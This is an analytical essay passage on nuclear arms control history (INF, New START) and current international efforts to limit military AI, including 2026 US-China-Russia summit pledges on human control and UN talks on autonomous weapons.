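At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons. The talks broke down over Reagan's planned missile defences, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts. The next year they agreed to the much narrower Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

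By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Many were modern weapons that the two armies had only recently deployed. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many, partly because Gorbachev wanted to spend less on arms. But he also removed a threat that only his side faced, since the American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, while the Soviet ones could not reach most of the United States.

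Inspectors checked the declared bases, watched the missiles being destroyed, and could return at short notice. They also permanently monitored one factory in each country. The inspections and monitoring ended in 2001, when the period set in the treaty ran out. American intelligence officials say Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s. They say Russia tested it first at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles not meant for use on land, and then at short range from a mobile launcher. This made each kind of test appear legal, but by combining them, the officials say, Russia was able to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

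The United States made the accusation public in 2014. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States tried diplomacy and sanctions, then withdrew from the treaty on 2 August 2019, after six months' notice. It tested a missile of the banned type 16 days later.

The United States therefore retaliated about a decade after the first tests, but the delay did little harm because a few battalions of cruise missiles could not give Russia a decisive advantage. The treaty's greatest weakness was that China had never joined. China had built a large force of missiles in the banned range, and American officials wanted to be able to match it in Asia. It is hard to know whether the United States left the treaty mainly to punish Russia or because the limit no longer suited it.

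### Strategic arms and New START

The first agreement to limit long-range nuclear weapons, SALT I in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not the number of warheads. Both countries then put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew by thousands during the next decade. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules and added inspections.

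New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged thousands of notices about where their weapons were. Both had met the limits by 2018.

The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty but said it would stay within the limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and notices, but it also kept to the limits. This response was much closer to tit for tat than to grim trigger. Without inspections, however, each side became less certain about the other. In January 2025, the US State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts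 of 2024.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but no formal agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that American officials want China to join any replacement because the Pentagon expects China to have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade. China refuses to negotiate three-way cuts while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

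Adding a third power makes terms much harder to agree on. If the United States insists on at least as many warheads as Russia and China together, and Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has none.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they announced no arms control talks. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the private discussion of "containing the growth of nuclear weapons" very robust, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

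Reagan and Gorbachev made the same declaration about nuclear war in 1985, and Mint credits it with helping to prepare the way for the INF Treaty and START I. But American and Soviet negotiators had already been meeting in Geneva since March of that year. As of 2026, the three powers have made the declaration but are not holding similar negotiations.

### How arms races end

In their study of arms races for the collection that Oye introduced, George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson compare three ways to bring about restraint. A state can act alone and hope to change its rival's behaviour, the two can bargain through their actions without a written agreement, or they can negotiate. The best choice depends on the payoffs and on how well each side can interpret the other's actions.

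On 27 September 1991 President Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two governments signed no treaty on these weapons and arranged no inspections. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, partly because of treaties, but much of the reduction happened because the Cold War had ended and neither government wanted so many.

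The selection problem applies here too, but the treaties were still useful. Bush had more reason to take a risk because years of negotiation and INF inspections had shown him how the Soviet government behaved. New START also gave the United States and Russia information that neither has been able to replace since they stopped exchanging it. Treaties may do more to preserve restraint that governments already want than to create it.

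The quick exchange of 1991 also depended on a change in the payoffs. A similar offer in 1951 would probably have failed, because each side then had much more to fear from being weaker. A generous first step toward an agreement on AI may not have the same effect during an intense rivalry.

### Why the record cannot test a world government

States signed the successful treaties where conditions were favourable enough. Supporters of a world government are most concerned about agreements that states would not sign, such as the Baruch Plan, so the successful treaties don't show that an enforcer is unnecessary.

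The failures don't show that a world government would have done better, either. It might also have missed Biopreparat's laboratories. It could have forbidden Japan to leave the naval treaty in 1934, but if Japan had left anyway, it would have had to back down or start a war. Whether that war would have been smaller than the one Japan later fought depends on how strong the world government was, which we can't learn from history.

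The fact that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 is also only weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the annual risk of nuclear war had been 1 percent, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would have been about 44 percent. If the risk had been 0.1 percent, the chance would have been about 92 percent. The outcome is therefore about twice as likely under the lower risk, so a person who began by thinking the higher risk four times as likely as the lower should still think it about twice as likely.

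The record shows that, without a world government to enforce agreements, great powers can limit a visible weapon for more than a decade, but can also conceal a large illegal programme for just as long.

### Talks on military AI

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not cover the software that warns leaders of an attack or suggests how to respond, and the two governments set up no way to check that either side is complying.

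American and Chinese delegations discussed AI again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reports that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other private groups away from the most powerful models. Both governments would gain from this without conceding anything to the other. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said in an interview that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead.

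In September the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. War on the Rocks classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misunderstand each other.

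The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid misreading each other's moves. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous incidents between their ships. But such arrangements are easy to abandon. In 2023 Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces required by the Vienna Document, a European agreement.

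A hotline can help an existing agreement to show restraint last longer. In the earlier example, an agreement that collapses at the first false alarm has a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years when false alarms occur in 5 percent of years. If a phone call cleared up half of those alarms, the chance would rise to 60 percent. The United States and China have not agreed to limit AI development, but a hotline could still help them avoid a war over a machine's mistake.

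In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. Six days later the American Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

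After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Bessent's descriptions of it also differ. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying, more narrowly, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation in which thousands of drones then chose their own targets.

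Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". His description suggests that the agreement is shallow by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, though it could still prevent accidents.

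The United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons aim at a binding limit under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts met twice in 2026 and in September agreed on a text that defines these weapons. news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht* reports that the lack of a common definition had been one of the main points of dispute. The experts' final report also set out "elements for an instrument", which Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged states to turn into a treaty within a year.

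The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide whether to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons. They work by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. The campaign group Lex International lists the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a ban.

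| | What it limits | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| **Statement of 2024** | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons | None |
| **Dialogue and incident channel** | Nothing | No limit to verify |
| **Understanding of November 2026** | Starting a major operation without a person, if Bessent's account is right | None |
| **UN experts' text** | Nothing yet | None |

Even with inspectors, the two promises about human control would be hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile, but it can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely confirmed a computer's recommendation.

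### Is AI harder to limit than earlier weapons?

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI is harder to limit than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It compares them on eight points:

- how much strategic value the technology has
- whether its civilian and military uses can be separated
- whether others can verify a limit
- how much a violator's reputation suffers
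- how hard it is to start building
- whether states have substitutes
- how fast the technology changes
- whether economic and military motives push the same way

As evidence, the paper cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had no agreement on drones, and people piloted most of the drones remotely. This increase shows that armies at war want a useful weapon, not that they would refuse to keep people in control of it.

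States fighting for survival have sometimes refrained from using weapons they had. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany both had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield, largely because each expected the other to retaliate. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate in kind.

The comparison also changes with the kind of AI. These are rough judgements, based on the cases above and the evidence on verification in the previous section:

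| | Battleships | Biological weapons | Training the most advanced AI | AI software in weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can rivals find it?** | Usually | Rarely | Usually, while it needs large data centres | Rarely |
| **Can they tell it from civilian work?** | Yes | Often not | Often not | Sometimes |
| **Who can build it?** | A few navies | Many states | A few companies and states | Many states |
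| **How long might a lead last?** | Years | Briefly, if at all | Unknown, perhaps permanently | Months |

On this evidence, AI would be easier to control than biological weapons in some ways and harder in others. Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a large training run today than a germ laboratory in the 1970s, and far fewer organisations could carry out such a run. Software in weapons is about as hard to check as biological weapons were, and armies have more use for it. Most states could give up biological weapons because they saw little military value in them or had nuclear weapons instead, but they have no obvious substitute for software that finds targets faster than people can.

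The case for pessimism about AGI rests mainly on the last row of the table. Russia's illegal cruise missiles and the Soviet Union's germ weapons went unanswered for years, and their rivals survived because neither weapon gave a decisive advantage. Great powers have never kept a deep agreement on a technology they expected to give a decisive advantage. They came closest in 1946, in talks on the atomic bomb, but those talks failed.
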